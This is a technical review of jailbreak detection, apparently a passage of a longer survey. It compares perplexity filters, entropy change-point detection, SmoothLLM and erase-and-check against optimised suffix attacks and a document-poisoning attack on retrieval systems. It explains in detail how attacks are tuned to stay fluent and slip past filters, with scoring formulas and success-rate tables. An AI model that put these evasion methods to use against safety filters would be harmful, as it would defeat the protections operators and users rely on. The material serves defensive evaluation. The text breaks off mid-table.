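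None of this helps much with persuasive jailbreaks. Alon and Kamfonas's trained classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set. More recently, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) audited a perplexity detector against attacks that rely on meaning, using 3,000 records covering five thresholds. The detector flagged none of them, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The audit treats this as a deployment mistake, because the filter's inventors had already warned that it fails on prompts written by people.

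### A test on retrieved emails

Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter on indirect prompt injection. In their scenario, a user asks Gemini for something ordinary, such as a summary of an email, and an attacker has planted text in the email to make Gemini send them the user's passport number. The filter scored only the retrieved email, the only part of the input the attacker controlled. This is a sensible choice for any application that tracks where its text came from, because the user's own words can't dilute the attack's score or cause a false alarm.

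The study used three automated attacks. Beam Search adds a suffix of random-looking tokens. TAP and Actor Critic both use a language model to write and revise instructions in ordinary language. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter flagged 1% of harmless emails. On Gemini 1.5, they measured the share of attack texts that the filter detected. On Gemini 2.0, they measured how often an attack both worked and got past the filter. The last column shows results for attacks optimised with the filter in place.

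| Attack | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Detected, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Success on Gemini 2.0, no filter | Success with filter | Success with filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 75% | 68.75% | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

As expected, the filter detected most of the random-looking strings and none of the readable instructions. It did slightly better on Beam Search strings that the researchers had computed on Gemma 2, an open Google model, and then used against Gemini 1.5 Pro. It detected 90% of these while flagging 0.56% of harmless emails. With a window of twenty tokens, it detected 81% of the Beam Search attacks with no false positives, and 90.5% with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

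More surprisingly, Beam Search still succeeded 97.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0. This is probably partly because the table's detection rate covers all the strings an attack produced, whereas its success rate is that of the best one. If a filter detects three-quarters of an attacker's strings, the attacker can still reuse any of the remaining quarter that work. Shi and colleagues also warn that results for defences on Gemini 1.5 often failed to hold on Gemini 2.0.

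Beam Search and TAP were less successful when the attack was adapted to the filter. But texts optimised without any filter got through nearly every time, so the lower success rates don't show that the filter is safe from informed attackers. Shi and colleagues suspect that defences can make the search harder to steer while leaving the model just as vulnerable to the right text.

As described in this study, the filter refuses an input when its log-likelihood is above the threshold. But strange text has a low log-likelihood, so an implementation has to compare the negative log-likelihood with the threshold.

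### Code, web addresses and mathematics

Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity without being attacks, and that one threshold and one window length may not suit every topic. A web address, for example, often contains an identifier made of random letters and digits. If capitals count separately, each character has 62 possible values, so a token that covers two of them has 3,844 equally likely values, and even the best model's loss on it averages about 8.3 nats. Ten such tokens in a row give a ten-token window a perplexity of 3,844, which isn't far from that of an optimised suffix. A user who pastes in a link to a recipe could therefore trigger the filter.

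Code and mathematics are more predictable, but programmers and mathematicians choose names and symbols freely, and a scoring model trained mainly on prose may have seen few similar examples. The operator can reduce false alarms by including enough of these texts in the harmless sample, but that raises the threshold for everybody, including attackers. Removing web addresses before scoring, or setting separate thresholds for code and prose, would keep the threshold for prose low but give attackers a place to hide an adversarial string. Any text that the filter skips needs another check.

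### What a flag should trigger

Even a filter that catches every attack will mostly flag honest people if attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the filter catches all of them, and it flags 8.87% of harmless prompts, the average rate for the windowed filter in the 2023 experiment. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are attacks and 99,900 are harmless. The filter flags all 100 attacks and about 8,861 harmless prompts, so the share of flags that are correct is

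100 / (100 + 8,861) ≈ 1.1%

or about 1 in 90. The next table repeats the calculation for other false positive rates, and for a service where attacks are a hundred times rarer. It still assumes that the filter misses nothing.

| Harmless prompts flagged | Correct flags if 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack | Correct flags if 1 prompt in 100,000 is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8.87% | 1 in 90 | 1 in 8,871 |
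| 1% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.05% | 2 in 3 | 1 in 51 |

The 1% rate that Shi and colleagues tested with would therefore be too high for a filter that blocks prompts outright. More than 1 in 100 prompts in Alon and Kamfonas's test set were attacks, so precision, and with it the F2 score, would be lower on a service with fewer attacks. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025), an evaluation of several safety filters, argues that once a filter detects most attacks, the priority should be to reduce false positives.

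Jain and colleagues suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of dropping them. The prompts could be paraphrased or passed to a slower, more accurate classifier, which would have to process only about 9% of the traffic. If this second check also detected every attack and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts it received, about 89 of the 8,861 false alarms would remain, and more than half of the final flags would be correct. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second filter that also looked for strange text would probably wrongly flag the same web addresses, so a guard model that judges content is a better choice. If a prompt is blocked only when both checks flag it, an attack gets through when either one misses it.

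Jain and colleagues also suggest using flags to help identify malicious users. Someone testing one suffix after another would probably trigger the filter repeatedly, which is stronger evidence than a single flag. But at a false positive rate of 8.87%, an honest user who sent twenty prompts would have an 84% chance of at least one flag, if each prompt carried the same independent risk. People who write code all day would trigger it more often. Before suspending accounts on this basis, an operator needs to know how many flags honest users collect and should have a person review the prompts.

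## Optimised text that reads fluently

GCG's suffixes look strange because its search doesn't penalise strange text. A good perplexity filter would be a lasting defence if suffixes had to look strange to work, but if fluent text can lower the loss just as well, the filter only catches attackers who use the older methods.

A rough count suggests that fluent attacks should exist. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of twenty tokens. Text with a perplexity of 20 has effectively 20 choices for each token, so about 20²⁰, or 10²⁶, of those strings are fluent. That is only one string in 10⁶⁴, so a search that ignores fluency will almost never find one. But 10²⁶ is far more than anyone could test, and the attacker needs only one that works. The count doesn't prove that a working fluent string exists, but it suggests that the attacker needs a search that stays among the fluent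 strings. Jain and colleagues used a search that didn't stay among them, and they failed to get low perplexity and a successful attack together.

### Four routes to fluent text

Jain and colleagues tried the simplest approach, which is to add a readability term to the score and leave the rest of GCG unchanged. But swapping a single token usually spoils a sentence, so the search rarely gets from one readable suffix to another.

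A program can avoid this by writing the suffix from left to right, as a language model writes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, did this with gradients. Their program chooses a token, adds it to the suffix and moves on without changing it again. It scores each candidate token by

score = log p(token | text so far) + w × log p(target opening | text so far, token)

where the weight w sets how much the jailbreak matters compared with readability.

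Adding the two terms gives the attack more freedom where several next tokens are plausible. Suppose that w is 1 and the text so far ends in "for a school". The model gives "breakfast" a probability of 0.20 and "kitchen" 0.15, but "kitchen" raises the log-probability of the target opening by 0.5 nats more. The program chooses "kitchen" because its readability term is only 0.29 nats lower. If the text ends in "pan", "cakes" might have a probability of 0.98 and "ther" 0.0001. The same 0.5-nat advantage for "ther" can't make up for a readability term 9.2 nats lower, so the program completes the word "pancakes".

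Like GCG, the program uses the gradient to shortlist tokens, then tests them by running the model. Zhu and colleagues take readability into account at both stages, because a shortlist based on the gradient alone contains almost no readable tokens. BEAST, one of the attacks Boreiko and colleagues tested, also extends a suffix token by token, but it samples candidates from the model's own predictions and needs no gradient.

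An attacker can also train a language model to write attacks. The model already writes fluent prose, so training has to make its prompts effective while keeping them fluent. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning and rewarded it partly for coherence. Training takes a lot of computation, but generating each new prompt afterwards takes little.

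The last route is to find a string by any method and have a language model rewrite it as prose. This looks unlikely to work for many GCG suffixes, because they depend on their exact tokens. It is more likely to work if the string contributes something ordinary words can express, such as the answer formats Zhao and colleagues found in some of their suffixes.

Two methods from 2023 share the name AutoDAN, after "Do Anything Now", a well-known handwritten jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues' method uses gradients to generate text from scratch. Liu and colleagues' method, which is the genetic algorithm in Wang and colleagues' survey of jailbreak filters, combines and alters handwritten jailbreaks, so it starts with readable text but needs existing jailbreaks.

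### The gradient-based AutoDAN against a perplexity filter

Zhu and colleagues compared their method with GCG and with a regularised GCG, which has a perplexity term in its score. They optimised each suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on 25 others. Their filter used Vicuna-13B to compute the perplexity of the suffix alone, given the request before it. This favoured the defender, because a real filter doesn't know where a suffix begins. They set the threshold at 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 ordinary prompts that people had sent to chatbots. On Vicuna-7B, the results were:

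| Method | Perplexity of suffix | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| Regularised GCG | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| Gradient-based AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The ordinary prompts had a median perplexity of 126, about ten times that of the AutoDAN suffixes. Lowering the filter's threshold would therefore block ordinary prompts before it blocked the attack. To bring AutoDAN's success rate below 60%, the filter had to flag more than 90% of ordinary prompts.

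In a second test, Zhu and colleagues used suffixes computed on Vicuna-7B to attack GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Azure already had content filters for prompts and responses, and they put their perplexity filter in front of these. The table gives the share of GPT-4 attacks that remained after each stage.

| Stage | GCG | Regularised GCG | Gradient-based AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
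| Passed the perplexity filter | 0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Also passed Azure's prompt filter | 0% | 25.8% | 79.4% |
| Also got an answer from GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 29.4% |
| Also passed Azure's response filter | 0% | 0% | 28.9% |

On GPT-3.5, 58.9% of the AutoDAN attacks and 7.5% of the regularised GCG attacks survived all four stages.

The perplexity filter explains little of GCG's failure here. Even without it, the GCG suffixes worked on only 12.8% of attempts on GPT-3.5 and never on GPT-4. The final figure for AutoDAN is probably also too high, because Zhu and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. In a separate sample of 200 GPT-4 replies to AutoDAN prompts, that method gave a success rate of 23.5%, while human judges counted 10.5% as successes. The filter result matters more today than the success rates, because both target models are long out of date and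 a perplexity filter checks only the prompt, whatever the target model.

The gradient search was scored only on readability and the target opening, but many of the suffixes it produced resembled handwritten jailbreaks. Some used something close to a cover story, setting the request in a fictional city of the future. Others asked for the answer in another language or gave detailed instructions about its format. Zhu and colleagues connect these suffixes with mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, the two failures of safety training that Wei and colleagues described.

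Fluent suffixes may also be easier to reuse. When Zhu and colleagues optimised suffixes on a single request to Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's worked on 77.6% of new requests and GCG's on 44.0%. On Pythia-12B, GCG did slightly better, although 84% of requests to that model succeeded without any suffix.

### What fluency costs the attacker

Vicuna was easy to jailbreak, so the program could choose readable tokens and still succeed. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was harder, Zhu and colleagues found a trade-off between readability and success. With the usual weight on the jailbreak, AutoDAN suffixes had an average perplexity of 225 and worked on 11.3% of new requests, about the same success rate as GCG. A higher weight raised the success rate to 35.0% but also raised the average perplexity to 769. That average is just under the filter's threshold of 884, but individual suffixes varied so much that the filter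 would probably have stopped some of them.

The number of possible strings helps explain this. A perplexity limit of 1,000 leaves about 10⁶⁰ strings of twenty tokens, while a limit of 20 leaves 10²⁶. Each tightening of the limit removes nearly all the remaining candidates, and few candidates work on a resistant model even without a tighter limit.

To compare attacks fairly, Boreiko and colleagues held them all to the same fluency limit and measured the computation each one used. Their limit comes from a bigram model, an n-gram model that considers only pairs of neighbouring tokens:

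p(token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token

Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs of tokens in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. If "school" occurred a million times in the data and "school breakfast" 2,000 times, "breakfast" would have a probability of 0.002 after "school". The model adds one to each pair's count so that unseen pairs don't get a probability of zero. Using longer runs of tokens made the filter worse, because too many of the runs in natural text never occurred in the data.

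The filter computes perplexity in a sliding window of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if the perplexity of any window reaches 38,276. The researchers chose this threshold to let through 99.9% of windows of natural text. They then ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 HarmBench requests and a system prompt that told the model to be careful. Finally, they restricted each attack to candidates that passed the filter. The table gives average success rates.

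| Attack | Method | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random changes to a suffix inside a ready-made template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Gradient-guided changes to a suffix | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Genetic AutoDAN | Evolution of handwritten jailbreaks | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a language model | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Left-to-right sampling of likely tokens | 10% | 9% | 10% |

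The paper prints an average of 9% for the original GCG attack with the filter, but its figures for the ten models average 0.9%.

The filter stopped PRS and GCG almost completely at first, but once the attacks were adapted to it, their success rates were only seven and four percentage points lower than they had been without it. Both then succeeded more often on average than the three attacks designed to write fluent text, whose success rates fell little under the filter but were much lower to begin with. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that constraining a strong search works better for an attacker than using a method built for fluency.

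That conclusion is better supported for PRS than for GCG. The genetic AutoDAN beat the adapted GCG on Gemma 2 (50% to 30%) and Starling (64% to 56%), and GCG didn't work at all on the smallest Llama 3.2 model. PRS uses no gradients, and its ready-made template presumably accounts for part of its success. PAIR also did far worse here than in the tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues. The different target models, the careful system prompt and the use of an older model, Mixtral-8x7B, to write the prompts may all have contributed. These results don't show that readable attacks are weak in general.

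Text can also pass the filter without being readable. The adapted PRS suffixes for Llama-2-7B use more common words than the originals, but still in no sensible order. Their median perplexity, computed with Llama 2, is 56,338, down from 784,487 for the originals. That is still far above the threshold of 884 in the AutoDAN test, although that test computed perplexity with a different model. A bigram model accepts text in which each neighbouring pair is plausible, even if the whole makes no sense. The small losses in the table therefore show the effect of passing a lax filter, and the AutoDAN results on Llama 2 are better evidence of how much an attack loses when its text has to be readable.

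A stricter filter does make attacks harder, but it also blocks more honest prompts. With a threshold that rejected 5% of natural text instead of 0.1%, it was hard to get PRS above a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Even at the 0.1% threshold, the filter worked far better for English than for most other European languages. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the HarmBench requests, it rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish. They describe the rates for simpler languages such as German as relatively low, but 29% would be too high for any service with German customers.

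Evading a filter can also take more computation. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, the bigram filter cut the success rate of PRS from 90% to 62% and increased the computation the attack needed by half. A filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity in windows also cut the success rate to 62%, but the attack needed almost seven times as much computation as it did with no filter. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such an increase gives a false sense of security, because researchers with a limited budget might give up and report that the defence works. A sevenfold increase could still deter some attackers, but it won't stop those with enough computing power.

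### Fluent suffixes without gradients

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, found a way to make fluent suffixes that takes less computation than GCG. They work with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. At the first position of the reply,

gap = highest logit of any refusal token − highest logit of any affirmative token

If the best refusal token has a logit of 12 and the best affirmative token has a logit of 8, the gap is 4, and the refusal token is about 55 (e⁴) times as probable. Safety training widens this gap. On AdvBench requests, the median gap was 0.8 for the base version of Llama-3.2-1B and 12.7 for the safety-trained version. A suffix that reduces the gap to zero makes an affirmative start at least as likely as a refusal.

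The search tries only tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, usually between 30 and 99 of them, and estimates how much each would narrow the gap. This keeps most of the suffixes fluent, and they tend to sound like a polite assistant offering to help. The small pool also makes the search fast. Li and Liu found eight suffixes in about two minutes on one GPU, compared with about five hours for a single GCG suffix, although a single suffix from their method was no more successful on average than one from GCG. They searched on the smallest model of each family and reused the suffixes on larger ones, with up to 72 billion parameters.

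The five most fluent kinds of suffix that Li and Liu list had a median perplexity of 23, compared with 29,885 for their GCG suffixes. Two other kinds had perplexities of 720 and 3,086. Li and Liu tested all eight kinds against two filters. One rejected prompts with a whole-prompt perplexity above 1,000, and the other, Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, checked the answer. The table averages results over 13 open models and counts a request as broken if any of eight suffixes worked.

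| Suffixes | No filter | Perplexity filter on the input | Llama Guard 3 on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Logit-gap steering | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all the GCG attacks and almost none of the fluent ones. It also let through most of the random characters, so it was not a strict test of fluency. The comparison with GCG is fairly weak too. Every suffix ended with a short affirmative opening such as "Sure, here's", and that opening alone worked on about 35% of requests, as often as a single GCG suffix followed by the same words. Seven of the eight GCG suffixes for each family also came from a much shorter search than the original algorithm's.

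Llama Guard 3 greatly reduced the success of all three kinds of attack, blocking them at similar rates of 52% to 56%. It checks the answer, so the fluency of the attack made no difference. The logit-gap suffixes still succeeded more often because they tended to fail on different requests from one another, so eight of them together covered more requests than eight GCG suffixes did. Adding the perplexity filter to Llama Guard 3 cut GCG's success rate to at most 1.0%, but the logit-gap suffixes still succeeded 16.6% to 17.5% of the time. An operator who already had the output filter would therefore gain almost no protection against these fluent attacks by adding the perplexity filter.

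Li and Liu suggest that a defender could score only the suffix, so that the request doesn't dilute the score. The filter in the AutoDAN test did this and still let every AutoDAN suffix through. A suffix with a perplexity of 23 would presumably pass too, although a detector that follows the scores from token to token might find a pattern that an average hides.

Changing the model may help more. Li and Liu fine-tuned two models to resist four of the suffixes, then tested four others. On the seven-billion-parameter model, the other four worked on 1.5% of requests and a fresh search found none that worked, while refusals of harmless requests rose only to 1.7%. On the half-billion-parameter model, the other four still worked on 63.8% of requests, and a fresh search produced suffixes that worked on 56.2%. They tried only one training set-up, so it isn't clear that size made the difference. The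 suffixes also transferred poorly to Claude Haiku 4.5, a closed model from Anthropic. They worked on 5.4% of requests there, compared with 4.0% for the affirmative opening alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Documents more fluent than the real ones

Optimised text can also reach a model through the documents it retrieves. Many systems search a collection of documents for passages related to a user's question and give them to a language model to use in its answer. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers who plant a document in such a collection to make the answers useless. Someone might ask how long pancake batter should rest, and the planted document would claim that the sources disagree. The model would then discuss the disagreement without giving a time. This attack tests the same kind of perplexity filter, though it isn't a jailbreak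 because the answer contains nothing forbidden.

A language model wrote these documents. Each one repeats the question, adds a relevant passage so that the search will find the document, and then casts doubt on any definite answer. A program tested each version on the target system, and another language model rated how informative the system's answer was. The program kept the versions whose answers were closest to the desired vagueness and had the writing model revise them. The process used no gradients, and it had no perplexity term because the writing model already produced fluent text.

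The revisions had a modest effect. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the full method caused Llama-2-7B to give vague answers to 80.8% of questions, compared with 73.1% for unrevised first drafts of the documents.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how well perplexity, computed with Llama-2-7B, separated the planted documents from genuine ones. The AUROC was 0.760 on HotpotQA, where a filter that caught many of the planted documents would also have flagged many genuine ones. On Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions, it was 0.548, little better than chance. On FiQA, a set of financial questions, it was 0.197, which means that when a planted document was paired with a genuine one, the genuine one had the higher perplexity about 80% of the time. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore have removed the genuine documents first.

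Reversing the filter to flag unusually predictable text would raise the AUROC on FiQA to 0.803, but lower it to 0.452 on Natural Questions and 0.240 on HotpotQA. An operator would have to know in advance which kind of collection they had. The reversed filter might also flag well-edited documents and ones that honest people wrote with a language model's help.

Checking the answers for harm doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues ran standard safety classifiers on the answers, which flagged almost none as jailbreaks or refusals, because a vague answer about pancake batter looks like ordinary caution. Stricter control over who can add documents would help more, since the attack depends on adding a document to the collection.

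## Detectors that use token order, perturbation or the model's internals

Perplexity is an average, so it discards the order of the tokens. Twenty slightly unusual tokens add the same amount to a prompt's score whether they are scattered through the text or grouped at the end, although only the second arrangement looks like a suffix. Some detectors take order into account. Others alter the prompt to test whether an attack still works, or use the protected model's gradients. Another defence changes the model itself to disrupt the attacker's search.

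### Adding up small rises in uncertainty

In a fluent suffix, no single token or window has to stand out. CPD Online, the detector Alshaalan and Rodrigues present in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026), therefore adds up small deviations over many tokens. It is named after change-point detection, the statistical problem of finding when a series of measurements shifts.

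The measurement is the entropy of the model's prediction at each token:

H = −[p(v₁) log p(v₁) + p(v₂) log p(v₂) + …], summed over every token in the vocabulary

Entropy is high when many next tokens are plausible and close to zero when one is nearly certain. If four tokens are equally likely and the rest impossible, entropy is log 4, or about 1.39 nats. Unlike perplexity, it doesn't depend on which token actually comes next.

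A fluent attack needs positions where many next words are plausible, so that the attacker can pick the one that most helps the jailbreak. The gradient-based AutoDAN has many options after "for a school" and almost none after "pan". A long run of these high-entropy positions may therefore be a sign of optimisation, even if every word reads naturally.

CPD Online compares each entropy with a baseline, which is the median entropy over the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions). It divides the difference by a scale that reflects how much entropy normally varies there, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

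z_t = (H_t − baseline) / scale

W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The constant k is a slack term that slows the growth of the total, and the main experiments set it to zero. The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. It then goes back to the last token at which W was zero and takes the next token as the estimated start of the suffix.

Suppose that the baseline is 2.0, the scale 0.5 and the threshold 6.

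| Token | Entropy | z | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |

The alarm goes off at the sixth token, and the estimated onset is the fourth token. A single token with an entropy of 4.5 would have added only 5 to the total, and a few tokens below the baseline would then have lowered it again.

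To make the attacks hard to detect by perplexity, Alshaalan and Rodrigues collected 1,012 suffix attacks and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with perplexities matching those of the fluent attacks. The attacks came from GCG, both methods called AutoDAN, BEAST and AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write suffixes. Half of the harmless prompts came from a multilingual set of questions. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore performed at about chance level, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51.

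The main measure was F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, a filter that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67, so the figures below are less impressive than they look. The table shows each model's results at the window length with the highest F1.

| Model that computed the scores | Best window: F1 | CPD Online: F1 | Best window: AUROC | CPD Online: AUROC |
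|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

CPD Online was also much better at locating the suffix. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which it raised alarms only inside the suffix. For windowed perplexity, the share was 17% to 46%, partly because a window often covers both the suffix and the text before it.

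The other 20.4% of flagged prompts were harmless. Combined with the F1 score, this implies that CPD Online flagged roughly one harmless prompt in five. The harmless prompts were unusually difficult, so real traffic might cause fewer false alarms. But an operator couldn't use the detector to block prompts outright if the rate were close to this.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues compared running totals with simple thresholds on single tokens, using LLaMA-2-7B. The running total raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.82 for entropy, and from 0.73 to 0.87 for negative log-probability, the quantity that perplexity averages. The best detector in this comparison therefore used negative log-probability, and entropy isn't the main reason for the improvement, despite the paper's title. The researchers kept entropy because the system prompt gives them a baseline for it.

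CPD Online's advantage over windowed perplexity also depends on having examples of the attack when setting the threshold. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the threshold using all but one attack family, then tested the detector on the one left out. In three versions of this test, CPD Online's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, and windowed perplexity scored 0.01 to 0.02 higher. Both scores are low partly because each test set contained few attacks and many harmless prompts, which reduces precision. The comparison favours windowed perplexity, because the researchers chose the best window length for each attack and model in hindsight. With k at −0.5, which makes the total grow faster, CPD Online regained a lead of 0.02 to 0.03. The two methods will probably do about equally well against an unfamiliar attack.

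CPD Online adds almost no computation if the model's token probabilities are already available, so it could select which prompts go to a slower check. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them suffix attacks. The slower check was Llama Guard, which took about half a second per prompt.

| Guard model | Recall without gate | Recall with gate | Guard calls saved by CPD Online | Guard calls saved by best window |
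|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 85% | 82% | 42.2% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 67% | 65% | 33.8% | 13.5% |

The F1 scores stayed about the same, because recall fell only slightly and precision stayed the same or improved. At the thresholds with the highest F1, CPD Online saved 22.3% and 16.7% of the calls. But the gate treats every prompt it doesn't forward as harmless, and all the attacks in this stream were optimised suffixes. A persuasive jailbreak or a plain harmful request might never reach the guard model, so part of the saving would come from leaving those prompts unchecked.

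Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker might look for suffixes that keep entropy steady. Their benchmark includes some GCG suffixes optimised to evade Llama Guard, but none optimised to evade CPD Online. Such an attack might be hard, since it would confine the search to places where the next word is nearly fixed, leaving the attacker little choice. But Jain and colleagues had a similar reason for confidence in perplexity filters in 2023, and better search methods soon overturned it. CPD Online also assumes that the optimised string comes after the request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave strings at the beginning of a message, or in retrieved documents, to later work.

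### Random changes and a vote

An optimised suffix depends on its exact tokens, and one typo may replace several of them by changing how the tokeniser divides the surrounding text. GCG scores each candidate suffix exactly as written, and its loss does not reward suffixes that still work after small changes. A persuasive prompt can tolerate much larger changes, because the model can still follow the kitchen inspector's story if a few words are misspelled, and usually if the whole story is reworded.

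Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, measured how fragile suffixes are. With some kinds of change, altering 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix brought its success rate below 1%. Their defence exploits this as follows:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each at random.
2. Have the model reply to every copy.
3. Judge whether each reply is a jailbreak and take a majority vote.
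4. Return one of the replies that agree with the majority.

The defender doesn't need to know whether the prompt contains a suffix or where it is. If the defence changes 10% of the characters in the prompt, it changes about ten characters of a 100-character suffix on average, however long the rest of the prompt is. Padding the prompt, which hides a suffix from a whole-prompt perplexity filter, therefore doesn't help the attacker here.

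Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if it fails exactly when at least k of its characters have changed. On that assumption, they can calculate the probability α that a randomly altered copy no longer works. With N copies, the probability that the defence returns a harmless reply is

C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The effect of voting depends on whether α is above or below one half.

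| Chance that one altered copy fails as a jailbreak | Harmless reply with 1 copy | With 5 copies | With 11 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 1% |

The first row resembles a GCG suffix, and the second resembles a persuasive prompt that survives most typos. Voting makes the more likely outcome more certain, so adding copies strengthens the defence against brittle attacks and weakens it against robust ones. Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues found that inserting random characters barely affected their persuasive prompts.

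Robey and colleagues report good results for SmoothLLM against PAIR and against a version of GCG adapted to the defence. Others have found weaker protection against readable attacks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character changes as moderately robust against PAIR. In *TrapSuffix* (2026), Du, Fang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna-13B. It cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 2%, but reduced the genetic AutoDAN's only from 49% to 46%.

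Honest users get worse answers because the model replies only to damaged prompts. If 10% of characters change at random, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. A model can recover most misspelled words, but not a changed number, such as when 250 grams of flour in a recipe becomes 950. Code is similarly sensitive. According to the semantic smoothing study, these changes can leave a model unable to understand ordinary requests. Robey and colleagues call the loss in quality modest but not negligible, and say that well-chosen settings can reduce it.

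The defence also has to generate and judge several replies before returning one. In tests by Du and colleagues, it added an average delay of 39 seconds. An alternative replaces the random typos with rewordings that preserve the meaning. However, *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most related methods for text generation need a second language model to reword the prompt or judge the reply, which takes more computation and gives attackers another model to target.

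### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a procedure that removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the procedure labels the prompt harmful. This guarantees that if the filter flags a harmful prompt on its own, the procedure will still flag it after an attacker appends up to d tokens.

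When a twenty-token suffix follows the request for a pancake recipe and d is 20, the procedure checks 21 versions of the prompt, the last of which is the request alone. If the filter flags that version, the procedure must flag the whole prompt. This holds even if the attacker has optimised the suffix against the filter, because the last version doesn't contain the suffix.

The guaranteed detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, which Kumar and colleagues could measure without running any attacks. On AdvBench, this rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small classifier whose training examples also came from AdvBench.

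The guarantee doesn't cover a suffix longer than d, or a harmful request that the filter misses even in its plain form. It also doesn't help when a cover story rewrites the request, because erasing tokens can't recover the original wording. The guarantee applies only to attacks that hide harmful prompts, so researchers have to measure the false alarm rate in experiments.

Each shortened version checked is another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. For example, erasing the end of the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill". Kumar and colleagues included shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training data so it would accept them. When erasing up to twenty tokens, the procedure wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 2% using DistilBERT.

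The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can put tokens elsewhere. For a 100-token prompt and a limit of twenty erased tokens, the counts are roughly:

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues know of no existing attack that scatters its tokens in this way. They also tested versions that need less computation. One, which checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts, detected more than 90% of GCG attacks and took 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another, which uses the classifier's scores to choose which tokens to erase, also detected more than 90% in nine steps. Neither keeps the guarantee, so an attacker might find suffixes that evade them.

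### Paraphrasing and splitting tokens

Jain and colleagues tried to destroy the suffix by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase the whole attack prompt before passing it to the target model.

| Target model | GCG success, no defence | GCG success, paraphrased | Harmful request with no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
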